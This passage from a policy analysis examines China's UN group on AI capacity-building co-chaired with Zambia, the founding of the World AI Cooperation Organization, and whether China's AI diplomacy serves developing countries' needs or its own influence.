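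Other donors publish more. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office released an annual review of its £53 million AI programme for developing countries a year after the programme began. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025) scored the programme's outputs A+ and rated its risk as moderate. The office was assessing its own programme, and outputs are not the same as effects, but outsiders can see what it set out to do and challenge the score. A week-long workshop does not need a review on that scale, but a short survey asking participants six months later what they had used would be cheap and more informative than another attendance figure.

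The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned against relying on such figures. Compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of the panel's work by UNIN, a UN innovation network. The panel found that AI systems often perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and that countries can check for this with test sets developed with native speakers. A workshop could teach officials to commission such a test set, and it would be easy to see afterwards whether they had.

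### The October 2026 progress report

China published its own progress report on the first two years of the 2024 Action Plan at a forum on global governance held in Xiong'an, near Beijing, from 23 to 25 October 2026. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the report covered results, practical experience and "vivid cases" of cooperation, according to Xinhua. In Guo's summary, the main conclusion was that access to technology is a starting point and independent development is the goal. He said China should let other countries' needs guide the work, keep technology open source, and help to supply models, data and skilled people together.

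Guo gave no participant numbers or results from the workshops. He did not say whether China had met the plan's target of ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Only three workshops in the numbered series had taken place by then, and the first came before the plan. China may have reached ten by counting courses that other ministries ran.

Guo attributed the "major actions" of the plan's first two years to China, and none of them to the group.

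The clearest examples of practical help are bilateral. In July 2026 China delivered a version of Mazu, its AI system for severe-weather warnings, to Djibouti, and Xi promised to deploy the system in 30 countries (Xinhua, 2026). At Tsinghua, Milambo had also cited Chinese support with weather warnings and farming. Unlike any reported result of the workshops, the delivery to Djibouti has a named recipient, a product and a date. But China handed the system over directly at its own AI conference in Shanghai, and Xinhua reported no role for the group.

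## The group's place in China's AI diplomacy

After launching the group, China announced two larger AI projects that overlap with the group's work. On 26 July 2025, the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Fu later listed among China's own initiatives. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. A year later, 29 countries, including Zambia, signed a treaty to found it.

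### From a plan to a treaty

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is much broader than the 2024 plan on capacity-building. Its thirteen points range from technical standards and safety testing to clean power for data centres. Point 12 calls for leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. It also suggests events that match AI suppliers with buyers, and platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan mentions neither the group nor WAICO, although the group would have been an obvious channel for some of this work and had met in New York less than three months earlier.

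Outlook Business, in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, presented Li's proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would offer training, research partnerships and open-source models. Xi Jinping raised the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In a June 2026 white paper on global governance, the Chinese government called both for a new AI organisation and for the UN to lead the governance of AI, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*.

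Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO. China had evidently recruited members in private. One source, Caixin Global (2026), connects this effort to the group by reporting that work on WAICO accelerated after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity-building at UN headquarters. That wording comes from an AI-generated summary of Caixin's article, and it establishes only the order of events. The New York meetings may have helped China find interested governments, but it could also have found them through its embassies.

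Wang Yi signed for China, and deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. António Guterres attended. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their ambassadors or ministers, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. This brought the total to 37, and by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

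WAICO's first 37 signatories are mostly in Asia and Africa. They include large developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any G7 member. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the July conference, but Thailand did not sign. As with the group, taking part in an event does not mean a country has joined WAICO.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify it, according to Xinhua. So no other signatory had ratified it in nearly four months, which is not unusual for a treaty. Guo still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

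### What WAICO is for

The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its general aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). WAICO covers only civilian AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026) by Vision IAS, an Indian exam-preparation company. Resolution 78/311 has the same limit.

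SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives a fuller account of WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. In this account, a Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers.

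SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation:

- build AI capacity through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research
- match the supply of AI with demand for it, and support industrial cooperation and open-source software
- help the UN play a larger role, partly by carrying out the Global Digital Compact

The first of these closely follows paragraph 5 of resolution 78/311, and the group's stated purposes already include the Compact. WAICO has therefore taken on most of the group's agenda and added industry.

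WAICO may also work on technical standards. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists harmonising standards and making AI systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. Diplomats at an open meeting can discuss standards, but an organisation with permanent staff and working groups can draft them and keep asking members to adopt them.

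Digital Watch hosts the full agreement. SESEC's summary of it covers neither WAICO's funding nor the number of ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. China has made its own promises for the next five years. Besides the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning systems, Xi announced centres for applying AI with six regional blocs, including the African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League. Caixin Global describes the training as help for developing countries in general, which would mean a country can benefit without joining WAICO, but Vision IAS presents the whole package as support for WAICO.

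| | The group | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Informal, with no treaty | Intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty |
| Members | No public list | 38 founding members by November 2026 |
| Seat | None; meets at UN headquarters in New York | Shanghai |
| Staff | No known secretariat; CAST helps with events | A Secretariat; SESEC reported that the leadership was not yet settled |
| Money | No published budget; China probably pays for most activities | No terms in SESEC's summary; China has pledged training and other support |
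| Tie to the UN | An informal group of UN member states, not a UN body | Outside the UN system, but aims to support the UN |

### Whether WAICO replaces the group

In May 2026 Fu said that China and Zambia would keep asking member states for their views and "deepen practical cooperation within the Group of Friends". Fu then listed three Chinese AI initiatives, including the 2024 and 2025 plans. WAICO was not among them, although its signing was only ten weeks away. China may have wanted to keep the group separate from WAICO in New York, because many of the governments present had no intention of joining a Chinese-led organisation.

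The emphasis had changed by the autumn. In his October statement on the progress report, Guo listed the group among the steps China took in 2024, then pointed to WAICO and further ways of cooperating on capacity-building as plans for the future. In November he said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, almost the same terms Fu had used to describe the group in May.

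This may mean little. The October question was about a report on the previous two years, so a list of past steps was a natural answer. Guo also said that China had persistently carried out the initiatives on that list, which does not suggest that it had dropped any of them. The November question was about WAICO's treaty, so there was little reason to mention the group.

China also has reasons to keep the group, which can invite every UN member state to meetings in New York, including governments that would not sign the Shanghai agreement. China could use WAICO for training, industry and standards, and the group for diplomacy around UN resolutions.

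But no Chinese official has publicly described such a division of labour, and the group had done little practical work even before WAICO existed. The foreign ministry already runs the workshops that Fu credits to the group. If WAICO's Secretariat takes them over, the group will have only its meetings. The group will most likely continue in name, with an occasional event, while WAICO gets the money and ministers' attention. Informal groups seldom close formally, so a slow decline would be hard to tell apart from the present situation.

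### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The group is better placed than WAICO to support two UN initiatives on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess the evidence on the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to govern it. China had backed both a month earlier, in point 11 of its 2025 plan. In May 2026 Fu asked the group to help advance them. He wanted countries of the Global South to take an effective part in governing AI, so that it would not become a game for the rich.

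The group could do this with fairly few resources. Many small delegations in New York have nobody who specialises in AI. Briefings on the Panel's findings before each Dialogue, or a shared list of questions for the scientists, would help them take part. A common position would go further, but governments as different as those at the launch would struggle to agree on one.

There is little sign of such work so far. The Assembly had scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026, but a different group of friends ran the AI seminar there that month. The next session would be a convenient occasion for the AI group to do what Fu suggested. It is due in New York in 2027, alongside the science and technology forum where the group held its May 2025 event.

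Some Chinese commentators see a more political role for developing countries. Wan Zhe, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, argued in the People's Daily that China should support them in taking common positions at the UN and in WAICO, so that a few countries no longer dominate rule-making. Wan (2026) also mentions the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation as places to work together. Wan does not mention the group, although China founded it for international cooperation on AI capacity-building. One scholar's essay is not government policy, but the omission suggests that the group is not prominent even among people in China who write about the subject.

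### What Zambia gains

Zambia is mostly interested in practical help, and it has several arrangements with China outside the group. In June 2026 a delegation from its technology ministry met the Chinese ambassador to discuss digital infrastructure, innovation and training (Mulenga, 2026, *China pledges expansion of ICT ties with Zambia*). Two projects followed in the autumn.

On 26 October, Mulungushi University in Zambia's Central Province opened an AI-focused Confucius Institute. Confucius Institutes are Chinese-backed centres at foreign universities, usually for language and culture. Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026) describes Mulungushi's as the first in Africa to focus on AI. The praise in the article is not neutral, because it comes from an association of Zambians who studied in China, and the institute had been open for only two days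 when it was published.

A week later the Chinese technology company Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute, the Zambian government's digital agency, began a training programme for officials and technical experts. The subjects include national AI strategy, data centres, prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for a model) and AI agents (Xinhua, *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services*, 2026). The agency's head, Percy Chinyama, wanted AI to reduce the government's reliance on paper and improve its data. The programme is closer to technical training than the workshops in China, and it takes place where the officials work. It also gives Huawei, which sells data-centre equipment, a chance to influence the government's plans for data centres.

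It is unclear whether Zambia gained any of this from being co-chair. The role gives its ambassador a platform at the UN, and regular contact with Chinese officials must help. But a country evidently does not need to be co-chair to get Chinese AI. Djibouti, which has no known role in the group and is not among WAICO's first 37 signatories, received China's weather-warning system in July 2026.

Zambia has also bargained with China. A month after the country signed the WAICO agreement, senior Zambian officials set conditions on sovereignty in talks on AI infrastructure, skills and locally adapted applications (Whitehead 2026, *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*). In discussions of AI, sovereignty usually means a country's control over its own data, systems and policies. Guo said in October that China wanted respect for every country's "digital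 sovereignty". Beijing often invokes that principle against Western pressure, but Zambia can equally use it to guard against dependence on a Chinese supplier.

The conditions fit Milambo's call in May for partnership. Signing the agreement evidently did not mean accepting China's terms on everything. Brilliant Habeenzu, the top civil servant in Zambia's technology ministry, was warmer at a conference in China in November. He praised China's role in AI cooperation and warned that uneven development of the technology could widen the gaps between countries, a Chinese state outlet reported. Habeenzu was speaking to the outlet as a guest, but Zambian officials have also expressed concern elsewhere about being left behind.

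### Real needs or political influence

UN officials and participating governments mostly describe China's efforts as a response to a shortage of AI resources in many countries. Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI could reproduce the old digital divide between North and South, according to Caixin Global. He called China's open-source models valuable to the world and asked for affordable computing power and more training. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted practical results, such as better access to advanced models and computing power. Vision IAS puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at 90 percent. That figure may be too high, but most governments do have very little computing power.

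This need is real and explains why countries attend the group's meetings, but the group may not be meeting it. Guterres's proposals did not rely on the group. He said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a separate UN capacity-building network, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. He also wanted common standards for testing models and assigning liability to be based on international law. So although he praised Chinese models, he did not endorse every part of China's diplomacy.

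Critics see the group as an attempt to gather support for state-centred rules and to spread Chinese technology. Lingua Sinica made the argument about rules when the group was launched. Some of the best evidence for it since then comes from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), in which researchers at China's Tsinghua University compared the membership rules, structure and priorities of fifteen international AI bodies and agreements. Among the designs for standing organisations, only WAICO's proposed one was open to any sovereign state, set no test of a government's values or political system, and focused mainly on development. The researchers concluded that a second pole of AI governance was forming around sovereignty and development, in contrast to an existing one built on rights and safety.

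That finding is about design and was published before the signing, so it cannot show how WAICO will behave, but it makes the critics' description harder to dismiss as Western suspicion. SESEC compared WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and noted that most members have limited technical capabilities. It left open whether the organisation would become genuinely pluralist or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. A ministry that trains its staff on one company's systems and builds its data centre to match will find it expensive to change supplier later, even if nobody asks it to support China at the UN.

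There are also good replies to the critics. An organisation that imposes no test of values does not require its members to share China's. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa hold competitive elections and have disagreements with Beijing, so it would be odd to treat their signatures as support for Chinese ideas about the state. Open-source models are easier to leave than a closed service, because a country can run and modify them itself. Zambia's conditions suggest that at least some governments know the risk of dependence and negotiate over it.

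The United States co-sponsored resolution 78/311 and attended the group's launch under President Biden, but has since moved away from this kind of cooperation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, published three days before Li proposed WAICO, the Trump administration aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and export American AI to allies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Washington's objection therefore extends beyond the group and WAICO to much of the UN's own efforts.

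Chinese commentators use the American position to support their own case. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese open-source research institute, which contrasts an inclusive approach led by China with an American one of export controls and exclusive technology blocs. The contrast is oversimplified, since China is also proposing controls on some AI exports, but it will persuade governments that want computing power and have no comparable American offer.

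The critics' case is much stronger against WAICO than against the group. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters in Shanghai and a possible role in standards, all of which could give China lasting influence. The group has none of these, and if China wanted a voting bloc at the UN, it has made very little use of the group to build one. The evidence better fits a more modest political purpose, which is to improve China's standing among developing countries at low cost, with Zambia as co-chair. China could have this purpose and still want to help those countries, since most donors want some credit for their aid.
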